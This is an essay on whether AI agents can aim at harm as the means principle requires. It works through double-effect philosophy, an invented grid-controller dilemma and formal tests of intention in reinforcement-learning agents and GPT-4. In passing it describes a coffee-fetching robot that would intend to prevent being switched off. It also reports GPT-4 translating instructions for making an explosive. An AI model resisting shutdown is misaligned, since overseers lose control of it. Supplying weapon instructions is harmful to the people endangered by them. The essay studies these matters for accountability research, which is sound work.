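# Whether AI systems can intend harm in the sense the means principle requires

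## The means principle and what it asks of an agent

According to the means principle, harming a person as a means to an end can be wrong even where it would be permissible to cause the same harm as a side effect of pursuing that end. Philosophers usually introduce the principle with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber drops his bombs to kill civilians, because he expects their deaths to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions depot and expects the explosion to kill civilians who live beside it. Even if both raids kill the same number of people with equal certainty and bring the end of the war equally close, many people think that the terror bomber does wrong and that the tactical bomber is permitted to go ahead.

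Both pilots cause the deaths and know that they will, but they differ in what they are trying to bring about. The principle therefore seems to apply only to agents that try to bring things about. Engineers now build software that picks its own steps toward a result, and some of those steps can hurt people. Whether such software can breach the means principle, or can only cause harm as a storm does, depends on whether anything in its workings amounts to aiming at the harm.

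### The principle and the doctrine of double effect

The means principle is closely related to the older doctrine of double effect. Thomas Aquinas is usually credited with that doctrine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. He argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he intends to save his own life and not to kill. Catholic moralists later turned the idea into a set of conditions. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* lists four: the act itself must be good or at least indifferent; the agent may permit the bad effect but may not will it; the good effect must not come about through the bad one; and the good must be weighty enough to compensate for the bad. In its traditional Catholic use, the doctrine is combined with an absolute ban on killing the innocent for the sake of a good end.

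The means principle keeps the distinction between harming as a means and harming as a side effect, but drops the absolute ban on harming as a means. A reason strong enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means, though a much stronger reason might. The principle doesn't specify how much stronger the reason must be.

The means principle does not excuse every harm that an agent merely foresees. The tactical bomber needs a proportionate reason for his raid, and the just war theorist Michael Walzer argued that such an agent must also accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. The customary law of war adds duties to warn civilians and move them away, which the standard bomber example omits. The principle also should not condemn everyone who causes harm on purpose. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may prod a tooth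 to find out where it hurts.

The condition that the good effect must not come by way of the bad one is ambiguous in a way that matters for machines. Roughley's *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* separates two readings. On the causal reading, the harm is a means if it was one of the causes of the good result. On the other, whether the harm is a means depends on how the agent saw things. Roughley argues against the causal reading with a case in which the tactical bomber destroys the depot, the children in a nearby school die, and the enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. The pilot had not planned this. On the causal reading, the deaths were a means to peace, so he acted impermissibly, but if the raid had achieved nothing, he would not have violated the condition. The causal reading therefore makes an act wrong because something good came of it, which is absurd.

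If Roughley is right about this, tracing causes cannot establish a breach of the means principle, because the harm has to be a means *for the agent*. On the causal reading, AI would pose no puzzle, since a power cut or a falling rock can be a link in a causal chain just as a pilot can.

A minimally rational agent who foresees a harm and acts anyway also accepts that harm as part of what she chose. In Roughley's example, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. She opts for what Roughley, following Gilbert Harman, calls a "total package", which includes the hangover. The tactical bomber likewise opts for a package that includes the children's deaths. Roughley rejects the doctrine, partly because he thinks the difference between aiming at one item in a package and accepting another matters less morally than its defenders claim. Others, including T. M.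 Scanlon, deny that an agent's intentions affect whether an act is permissible at all. But most of these critics grant that the difference exists, and whether a machine can aim at a harm or merely accept one remains a question however the moral dispute is settled.

### Nagel on being guided by harm

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, his 1979 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave an influential account of why it matters so much whether an agent aims at a harm or only expects it, and he explained more fully than most what aiming is. He imagines a car accident on a lonely winter road that leaves your passengers badly hurt. You run to the only house nearby, where an old woman is looking after her small grandchild, and beg to borrow her car. She panics and locks herself in the bathroom, and you cannot find the keys. You realize she might tell you where they are if you twisted the child's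 arm outside the door. A twisted arm is a far smaller evil than your friends' not reaching a hospital, yet most people feel that there is a serious reason against doing it.

That reason counts against *your* twisting the arm. It does not reduce to the badness of twisted arms in general, because you would not have to give up a comparable benefit to stop a stranger from twisting some other child's arm. Nagel takes the doctrine of double effect as a rough guide to when such reasons apply, which is when the agent chooses the maltreatment as an end or as a means. They also cover letting harm happen on purpose. If you let someone else twist the arm because you wanted the grandmother to hear the screams, the same objection would apply.

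He then argues that aiming at a result differs from knowingly producing it because the goal guides the act. An agent who aims at a result is ready to change course when circumstances deflect his act from it, but he does not adjust his act in this way to secure an effect he merely foresees. So if he aims at harm and the harm falls below the level his plan needs, he must treat that as a reason to restore it. In the example, if the child did not hurt, you would twist harder or try the other arm. When the child cries that it hurts, the cry is a plea for you to stop, but it also shows you that your plan is working.

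Nagel argues that harm should repel us, so if it guides our conduct at all, it should guide us toward getting rid of it. Someone who aims at harm is guided in the opposite direction, and Nagel describes this as "swimming head-on against the normative current". For him, this explains why aiming at harm is wrong. The account also explains an asymmetry between harm and good. Nobody thinks a good thing gains special importance when an agent uses it as a means, because an agent who aims at good is already moving with the current.

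Nagel himself raises the obvious objection that you do not want the child to suffer for its own sake, and are guided instead by the overall result, which is good on balance because your friends live and the child has only a sore arm. He concedes that this looks rational from outside. A person can step back from himself and choose among possible states of the world as though he were "taking a multiple-choice test", and someone who chooses that way is guided by good. But each of us is also the particular person who must carry out the choice, and that person's immediate aim is to produce pain, however good the total. Nagel thinks the two standpoints create a true dilemma with no natural resolution. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he traces the same clash between personal and impersonal views through problems about knowledge, free will, the mind and ethics.

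The reply may not persuade someone who already favours the outside view. But even if the moral explanation fails, the description of aiming still holds, because one can look for readiness to adjust in an agent's conduct. This can be called "guidance by harm", meaning that the agent selects and adjusts its conduct so that the harm occurs, and corrects course if the harm would otherwise not occur.

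### Three senses of intention

The word "intention" covers several things, and the means principle requires only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, as when a writer intends to finish an article by the end of the month; intentional action, as when she types intentionally; and the intention with which someone acts, as when she types in order to produce an opening sentence. Elizabeth Anscombe, the British philosopher whose book *Intention* shaped the modern subject, thought it implausible that the word has a different meaning in each use, and much of the literature tries to say what unites them.

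The means principle does not require an intention for the future. People can have such an intention without acting on it, as when a reviewer intends to write about a book he has not opened. They can also act without forming one in advance. Someone can wave an arm on the spur of the moment, and can presumably hurt somebody that way too.

Acting intentionally seems closer to what the principle requires, but the phrase is too broad. The encyclopedia adapts an example of Anscombe's in which a man takes a job pumping water into a house's cistern, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. In the ordinary sense, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their deaths and only wants his pay. By that standard the tactical bomber may well kill civilians intentionally, which would remove the contrast between the pilots. Another problem with ordinary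 usage is that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it, as research by Joshua Knobe has found. Many will be tempted to say that a man who swerves a runaway trolley onto a track worker to spare a rare wildflower intended the death, but that a man who does so to spare five people did not. If judging that someone intended harm already involves judging the act wrong, the first judgment cannot help support the second. The same bias could affect what people say about an AI system that has done something they hate.

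That leaves the intention with which someone acts. The terror bomber drops his bombs intending to kill civilians, with the further intention of breaking the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber drops his intending to destroy a depot, and killing civilians is not part of his purpose. In Michael Bratman's version of the pair, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, the pilot who bombs the munitions plant takes the children's deaths quite seriously into account in deliberating but does not intend them.

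Theories of intention disagree over what it takes to have such a purpose. The orthodox view in the philosophy of action explains it by a mental state, an intention that causes or controls the conduct. Another view holds that purposes in action are basic and should not be explained in terms of mental states and their effects. A third, following Anscombe, treats intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it. Whether a machine can have such a purpose may depend on which view is right.

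### The grid controller

Suppose a city hands its electricity grid to an AI controller that scores each available action by the number of people who survive it and takes the action with the highest score. Five patients in a hospital will die without more power, and one person in a house across town is on a ventilator. If the controller leaves the house connected, the resident lives and the five die, for a score of 1. If it cuts the power to the house, the resident dies and the five live, for a score of 5, so it cuts the power.

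The story so far leaves out *how* the cut saves the five, and there are two ways to fill it in. In the rerouting case the power that the house was using flows to the hospital. In the alarm case that power is no use to the hospital, but the failure of the ventilator sounds an alarm, and the alarm releases a reserve supply which keeps the five alive. The scores are the same, and so is the action. Yet the rerouting case resembles the tactical bomber's raid, since the resident's death contributes nothing to the rescue, and the alarm case resembles the terror bomber's. (Strictly, the alarm responds to the ventilator's failure and not to the death, so a defender of the controller could say that its plan needed only the failure. That is an instance of the closeness problem, the difficulty that an agent can claim to have intended only something near the harm.)

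If the ventilator had a battery that kept it running through a power cut, the rerouting plan would work as well as before, and the resident would survive too. The alarm plan would fail, because the ventilator would never stop, the alarm would never sound, and the hospital would get nothing. To rescue the five, the controller would also have to disable the battery.

| What the controller does | Score in the rerouting case | Score in the alarm case |
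|---|---|---|
| Leaves the house connected | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts the power, no battery present | 5 | 5 |
| Cuts the power, battery keeps the ventilator running | 6 | 1 |
| Cuts the power and disables the battery | 5 | 5 |

A controller that picks the highest score will leave the battery alone in the rerouting case, since 6 beats 5, and disable it in the alarm case, since 5 beats 1. Disabling it is the machine counterpart of trying the child's other arm. The battery test changes whether the harm occurs without changing anything before it in the causal chain, so it separates conduct that tracks the harm from conduct that only happens to produce it. The battery also bears on the duty to minimise side effects. If the controller in the rerouting case could supply one without giving anything up and did not, it would act wrongly by the standard that applies to the tactical bomber, even though it never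 aimed at the death.

Nagel's point about letting harm happen also applies here. Suppose a storm brings down the power line to the house, and the controller could restore the supply but doesn't because the alarm is about to sound. On Nagel's account, the objection to this controller is the same as if it had cut the power itself, provided that it can aim at things.

The closest discussion is about self-driving cars. Patrick Lin has described an autonomous car on a cliff road that meets a school bus in its lane and might sacrifice its passengers to spare the bus. Writers on such cases mostly ask whether programmers can rely on judgments about runaway trolleys, and what the car owes to its passengers and to pedestrians. They say little about the car's own intentions.

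Together, Nagel's and Roughley's accounts and the controller cases imply that an agent breaches the means principle only if it meets three conditions, though the wording here is neither Nagel's nor Roughley's. The harm must be part of why the agent chose the act, the agent must be ready to adjust its conduct to secure the harm, and the aim must be the agent's own.

An agent can be ready to adjust without being able or willing to do whatever it takes. A terror bomber may have only one bomb, or may lose his nerve, but it is enough that the civilians' survival gives him a reason to do something more. The aim must also be the agent's own, because harm can guide the behavior of things that nobody would blame. A heat-seeking missile turns when its target turns and passes any reasonable version of the battery test, but the person who aims at the death is whoever fired it. The missile has at most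 a derived purpose, which it has only because its makers or users have it.

The controller in the alarm case plainly meets the demand about adjustment, since the scores guarantee that it will disable the battery if it can. It meets the demand about explanation if its route to a score of 5 runs through the ventilator's failure and it chose the cut because of that route. Whether it meets the demand about ownership is less clear. The controller ranks whole states of the world by a number, much like the detached choosing that Nagel describes, and it is not obvious that it also has a personal standpoint from which the resident's death could seem especially important. Engineers also chose the scores, but people get many of their aims from parents and employers, so an aim's outside origin does not by itself settle whose aim it is.

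### Optimizing agents and language-model agents

The controller is an optimizing agent, a system that developers build or train to choose the actions that score highest on a given measure. Developers usually train such systems by reinforcement learning. At each step the system receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the system's internal settings to raise the expected total reward, often written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result is a policy, which maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Some systems also have a model of how their surroundings will respond and, like chess programs, search through possible futures before they act. Others have no such model and act as past rewards have shaped them to. In the battery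 test, a controller that searches and has the battery in its model will predict that cutting the power is useless until the battery is disabled or removed. A controller without a model, trained only on houses that had no batteries, may keep cutting the power while the five patients die, and change its behavior only after further training. The ventilator's failure explains why training made this second controller more likely to cut the power, though the controller may not represent that failure.

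A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, notes and instructions. Developers first train the model, a large neural network, to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it to follow instructions, using human ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program gives it an instruction, carries out any commands in its output (search for this, run that code, open this switch), adds the results to the text, and runs the model again, often hundreds of times. Files of notes preserve information that would otherwise be lost when the text grows too long. A grid controller of this kind might have no table of scores. An operator would type an instruction to keep as many people alive as possible, and the controller's later steps would depend on that instruction,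 its training, and the text it had already produced. Its log might contain a line stating that the ventilator's failure will set off the alarm, followed by the command that cuts the power. That would be a written plan that includes the harm, which the score-maximizing controller never produces, but the line's position in the log does not show whether it led to the command or merely came before it.

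## Intention as the outcome an agent acts in order to cause

We may not be able to tell from a log whether a line about the ventilator led the controller to cut the power, but we can also look for its reason by asking whether it would still have cut the power if the ventilator had been going to fail anyway. Several computer scientists have based definitions of intention on this kind of question. Under these definitions, an agent intends an outcome if its choice depended on the act causing that outcome. This doesn't require consciousness or an inner act of deciding, so an optimizing agent or a language-model agent could have intentions in the same sense as a person.

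### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. To compute what the agent would have done, they describe its situation with a causal model, a set of variables joined by equations. In a trolley case, one variable records whether the agent pulls the lever, another records whether the man on the side track dies, and an equation makes the death depend on the lever. The agent assigns probabilities to the different ways the world might work, and has a utility function, which gives each complete outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

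On a simple test, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his act made no difference to it. This test fails in some simple cases. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were about to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The test therefore wrongly implies that he intends neither death. It can also count an unintended outcome as intended. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could save her, and she dies. He would not have operated if surgery had no effect on whether she lived, so the test wrongly implies that he intended her to die.

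Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention in two stages. An agent intends to *affect* a variable by doing *a* if the variable belongs to a set that meets two requirements. First, if something else fixed every variable in the set at the value *a* would give it, some alternative action would be at least as good as *a*. Second, fixing only part of the set would not be enough to make this true. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were already certain, but he would still plant it if only one were, so he intends to affect both. If he cared only about Rufus, the certainty of Rufus's death would be enough to stop him, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

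The second stage identifies the value the agent is after. An agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value possible, and expects no other possible value to serve the agent better. By this definition, the surgeon intends to cure his patient.

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can depend on which alternatives the analyst considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who can fund either 5 schools and 4 clinics or 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs him 1. He picks the first programme, which is worth 8. Compared with the second programme, he intends only to help schools, because the second would be worth 9 if 5 schools were certain to get support. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to help both, because doing nothing would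 be worth only 5 if the schools were certain to get support and only 4 if the clinics were. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to whoever builds the model, and admit that people may disagree about which model is right. The choice matters little for the grid controller, whose obvious alternative is to leave the house connected.

### Ward and colleagues' replacement

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the method of fixing outcomes but object that the second stage allows an agent to intend things it does not believe it can influence. Their example is a recommender algorithm that scores when a person keeps watching. It gets its best possible result when the person falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends only the "watching"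 that happens while the person is asleep, and not the ordinary watching that explains its choice of programme.

Ward and colleagues build their own definition in three steps. In the first, an agent intended to cause an outcome with action *a* if another action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, though he knew he would.

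The second step covers agents that act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would be enough by itself. So the definition allows an outcome to be part of a larger set, as with Louis. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would make the alternative as good. Otherwise the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, would count as one of her aims.

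The third step ties intentions to circumstances, which Ward and colleagues call settings. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that. So the settings in which the outcome is fixed must also be minimal. In symbols, an agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

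E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed in the settings W as π would have made them],

where U is the agent's utility, Y includes the outcome, W includes the setting, and nothing in Y or W is superfluous.

To see what the third step adds, suppose that in the alarm case there is a one in ten chance that a storm will stop the ventilator whatever the controller does. Leaving the house connected then has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so the controller still cuts the power for a certain 5. If the ventilator were guaranteed to fail on calm nights, leaving the house connected would also score 5, so no guarantee is needed for stormy nights. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the controller therefore intentionally causes the failure only on calm nights. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not distinguish between calm and stormy nights.

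This does not obviously count against the older definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe intending to bring something about as prospective, and a controller that does not know tonight's weather has the same aim on either kind of night. The recommender example matters more for the means principle, which condemns the aim, because in that example the older definition leaves out the agent's actual reason.

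### The two controllers

In both grid cases, the controller cuts the power and scores 5. To apply the definition, we suppose the controller instead keeps the house connected, but a given outcome is guaranteed to happen anyway and its consequences follow. We then compare the resulting score with 5.

| Guaranteed while the house stays connected | Score in the rerouting case | Score in the alarm case |
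|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The ventilator fails | 0 | 5 |
| The resident dies, but the ventilator keeps running | 0 | 0 |
| The ventilator fails and the resident dies | 0 | 5 |
| Extra power reaches the hospital | 6 | 6 |

In the alarm case, if the ventilator is guaranteed to fail even while the house is connected, the alarm sounds and the five patients live, so leaving the house connected is as good as cutting the power. Without that guarantee, leaving it connected scores only 1. The set that contains just the failure is therefore minimal, and the controller intends the failure. In the rerouting case, the same guarantee kills the resident and sends no power to the hospital, so everyone dies. The failure cannot belong to a larger minimal set either, because extra power at the hospital is enough by itself to make leaving the house connected the better choice.

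The resident's death, however, is unintended in both cases. If the resident died of a heart attack while the ventilator was running, no alarm would sound, and the score would be 0. If the ventilator failed as well, the score in the alarm case would be 5, but the failure would have been enough without the death. The death contributes nothing to the rescue and lowers the score by one point, so it cannot belong to any minimal set.

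Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result in a variant of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back and the trolley stops only because it hits the man there. If the model has one variable for the hit and another for the death, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. They think a single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

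This means the controller intends the death if its model of the world treats a stopped ventilator and a dead resident as the same thing, but not if its model has enough medical detail to distinguish them. It seems strange that a controller could avoid breaching the means principle by knowing more about its victim. The mathematics therefore doesn't solve the closeness problem, though it is still clear that the alarm controller intends the ventilator's failure and the rerouting controller does not.

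Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion of intention. Ward and colleagues borrow a list of requirements for legal intent from the computer scientist Hal Ashton, which allows side effects to be *indirectly* intended. A man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By that standard, both controllers intend the resident's death, because both know it is certain. Ward and colleagues chose to define only direct intent, which excludes such side effects. That suits the means principle, since a definition that included indirect intent would not distinguish the tactical bomber from the terror bomber.

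### Intended means and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues also connect their definition to instrumental goals, goals an agent pursues because they help it reach something else. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans and to operate the espresso machine. If somebody might switch it off before the coffee arrives, it also intends to prevent that. The robot could leave out of its plan any step that was certain to happen without its help.

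They represent such situations as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Conversely, any diagram with such a chain can be given equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome. Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, had earlier established the same conditions with other colleagues for what they call an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent would gain or lose by controlling a variable through its decision.

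An engineer could use these results to rule out some intentions before building anything. Bob's utility does not depend on Alice's car, so no chain runs through the car, and he cannot intend to destroy it. In the grid cases, though, the diagram doesn't settle whether the controller intends the resident's death. The score counts the resident, so a chain runs through the death whether the power is rerouted or released by an alarm. Engineers could remove that chain by leaving the resident out of the score, but the controller would then have no reason to protect the resident.

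### Inferring intention from behaviour

The definition so far depends on the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues explain why with a story from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, a controller that had no information linking the house to a ventilator could not intend the ventilator's failure. But it is hard to find out what model of the world a neural network has, if it has one.

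They therefore offer a second definition, which relies on observation and does not require the investigator to know the agent's utility. The investigator fixes an outcome in the actual environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the set of fixed outcomes is minimal, the agent *behaviourally* intends the outcome.

Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the first one under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it would choose the best policy after any change to its environment. It must also abandon the alternative policy only for a strictly higher score. The alarm case shows why the second assumption matters. If the ventilator is certain to fail, cutting the power and leaving the house connected both score 5. A controller that settles ties by cutting the power would still cut it, and an investigator would wrongly conclude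 that it did not intend the failure. A tiny score penalty for operating the switch would break the tie and prevent this error.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to other researchers' published results on agents trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid obstacles and collect a coin. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end once a coin was directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Both agents would have appeared equally motivated to get the coin in levels where it was at the far right. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check every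 set of outcomes, so strictly the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

Ward and colleagues also test GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt that makes some outcome certain. In one exchange, a user who fears a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, provided the user is not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek medical help.

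In another set of exchanges, GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana", so it hints at a long yellow fruit. It stops hinting if the user has already mentioned a banana, but continues if the user mentions an apple. So GPT-4 intends the user to say "banana" and not "apple". When the instructions add that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steers the user toward "monkey" first and writes in its reasoning that this is a step toward its goal. Once the user has said "monkey", it moves on to "banana". Of the demonstrations, this is the closest to harming someone as a means, because getting the user to say "monkey" matters only as a way to get them to say "banana".

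In another exchange, a user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and GPT-4 complies. When the user adds that they already know how to make the explosive, and names it in English, GPT-4 refuses. The behavioural definition, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text was about until the user named the explosive, much as the driver did not recognize his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

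The difficulty affects the other language-model tests too. In a video game, an experimenter can move a coin and change nothing else. With a language model, the experimenter guarantees an outcome by adding words, which may alter the reply for reasons unrelated to that outcome. The ambulance sentence might have made GPT-4 more willing to discuss aspirin just by making the conversation sound medically supervised. The paper presents these exchanges as demonstrations. Each compares a single conversation with an altered version of it, and any difference in meaning counts as a change of policy. The results therefore show how one might look for intentions in a language model, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-4 had the intentions described.

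### Agents without a model of the world

An optimizing agent is model-free if it has no model of how its surroundings will respond. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such agents can still have intentions. After training, a model-free agent chooses by looking up the action its policy assigns to the current state. They compare this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, the fast and intuitive thinking behind most everyday behaviour. People act from habit without deliberating, and several philosophers hold that habitual acts can be intentional. Ashton and Franklin concede that many psychologists dispute Kahneman's division of the mind into two systems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

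Ashton and Franklin's main argument uses a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent can be said to want a result if it gets more reward for that result than for others. If an act led to the result more often than other acts did during training, then training made the agent more likely to choose that act. They treat this history as equivalent to having the belief and acting on it. But they add, "Perhaps we are stretching belief too far", because an agent with no model cannot know whether the result is possible from its current state.

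Ashton and Franklin then consider another of Duff's tests, which says that an agent intends an effect if she would consider her action a failure without it. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a value function, an estimate of how much reward to expect from each state. Ashton and Franklin suggest that one could test what such an agent is aiming at by looking for disappointment, which presumably means a result worse than the estimate.

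The model-free controller trained only on houses without batteries shows a limit of this test. When it encounters a battery in the alarm case and the five patients die, the reward falls far short of the estimate, so by this test the controller was aiming to save the five. But the estimate need not drop when the ventilator keeps running, because the controller has never encountered that state. The test therefore identifies the end more easily than the means, which the means principle requires us to identify.

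Ashton and Franklin reply that once we identify an agent's end, consistency requires us to count the necessary steps toward it as intended too. They accept that someone outside the agent must work out which steps were necessary, and they end by raising the possibility that model-free agents can be called intentional only in conjunction with their training environment. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test gives a similar result. If the ventilator is certain to fail anyway and the controller's policy can no longer change, the controller will probably still cut the power, so it does not behaviourally intend the failure. If the investigator lets it train again under the new conditions, and cutting the power carries a small penalty, it will learn to leave the house connected, so the controller counts as intending the failure only when considered together with its training.

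Criminal law offers a further reason for doubt. Automatism is a defence for people who act without awareness, for example in their sleep, and Ashton and Franklin consider whether model-free agents might resemble them. They think provocation fits fast thinking better. A provoked killer has momentarily lost control, and the law reduces his guilt without removing it. But he still knows that he is killing someone, and it is doubtful whether an agent without a model would know this.

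### How close an agent comes to the best plan for a harm

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed a measure to help investigators determine, after an accident, whether a machine was acting to cause it. Drawing on Bratman and on older work on artificial agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, they define an intention as a state of the world that an agent plans toward. Modern systems do not store their intentions in a readable form, so the investigators compare what the agent did with the best possible plan for causing the harm.

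Let P be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the harm from a given state. Let Pmax be the probability under the policy most likely to cause the harm and Pmin the probability under the policy least likely to. The *scope of agency* is Pmax − Pmin, which shows how much difference any agent could make. The *intention quotient* is

ρ = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin),

which is 1 when nothing could make the harm more likely and 0 when nothing could make it less likely. An investigator averages the quotient over the states that led up to the harm, giving more weight to states where the agent could make more difference.

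They tried this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk where a parked truck blocks the view and the road is slippery. If the average scope of agency was at least 0.5, they counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to avoid the collision. They therefore varied the road, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Adding 20 variations raised the averages to 0.84 and 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. In a comparison of three cars, the quotient ended at 0.86 for the first and 0.14 for the third. The second was still undecided, at around 0.53, when the method reached its limit of 100 scenarios.

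Cano Córdoba (2025) extends the framework in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, and explains why an agent that intends a harm might still fall short of the best plan for causing it. Its training may have stopped early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in an environment slightly different from the real one. He suggests setting the thresholds according to the standard of proof, higher for criminal cases than for civil ones. He also adds a measure of commitment, under which an agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high while the outcome is possible but not yet practically assured.

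The measure has a serious gap for the means principle because it can give an avoidable side effect the same score as an aim. Cutting the power makes the resident's death certain and leaving the house connected prevents it, so the quotient for the death is 1 in both the rerouting and alarm cases. Varying the scenario helps only if the two controllers then behave differently. If the house has a battery, the rerouting controller leaves it alone and its quotient for the death falls to 0, while the alarm controller disables it and its quotient stays at 1. Averaging the two scenarios gives the rerouting controller 0.5, which is undecided, and the alarm controller 1. Changing the weather or the time of day would leave both at 1.

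### Whether these tests find intentions or only goal-directed behaviour

Critics can accept all these calculations and still deny that they are about intention. The calculations may detect only goal-directed behaviour, meaning conduct that reliably reaches an outcome across changed conditions, whether or not a mind produces it. A thermostat turns on the heating but would not if the sun were going to warm the room, so on a literal reading of the behavioural definition, it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may ascribe intent to "a very broad range of systems".

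Ward and colleagues answer in part that ascribing intention to a system becomes more appropriate the closer it comes to being a rational agent that maximizes utility. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so it keeps heating even if someone opens a window. A robustly optimal agent would adapt to the window, the price of gas and anything else that affected its goal. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that one can infer a correct causal model of the environment from such an agent's behaviour. If so, an agent that passes the test robustly enough has more than a disposition to respond, because it must in some form represent what causes what.

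Ward and colleagues also argue that the alternative is vaguer, because researchers who want to avoid attributing minds to machines often write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing something without explaining what that means. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against describing language models with words such as "believes" and "intends". Ward and colleagues reply that a definition anyone can test gives "intends" a precise use. They limit their claim to the intention with which an agent acts and set aside intentional mental states.

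Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not know what the agent believes, so they say only that its behaviour gives evidence of intention, and the thesis notes that a random agent might behave the same way by chance. Ashton and Franklin give a practical reason for applying the concept of intention to machines. Competition law often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business, and some laws against deception also depend on intent, so a court that refused to find intent in an algorithm could not enforce them. That may be a good reason to have *some* concept of machine intent, but it does not show that machines have the kind of intent the means principle requires.

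The appeal to robust optimality works best for a controller that searches through possible futures with an accurate model. In the alarm case, the ventilator's failure is a step in the calculation that selects the cut, so it is literally part of the explanation of the act. For language models the argument is much weaker. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is approximately robust because it adapts to many kinds of task, but they conclude that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in a robustly optimal way. (Someone who agrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that having intentions is a matter of being usefully interpreted as having them may not need the assumption.)

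The definitions take the utility function as given, so even for the searching controller they don't determine whether the aim belongs to the controller or only to the city that installed it.

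## Intention as a plan the agent is committed to

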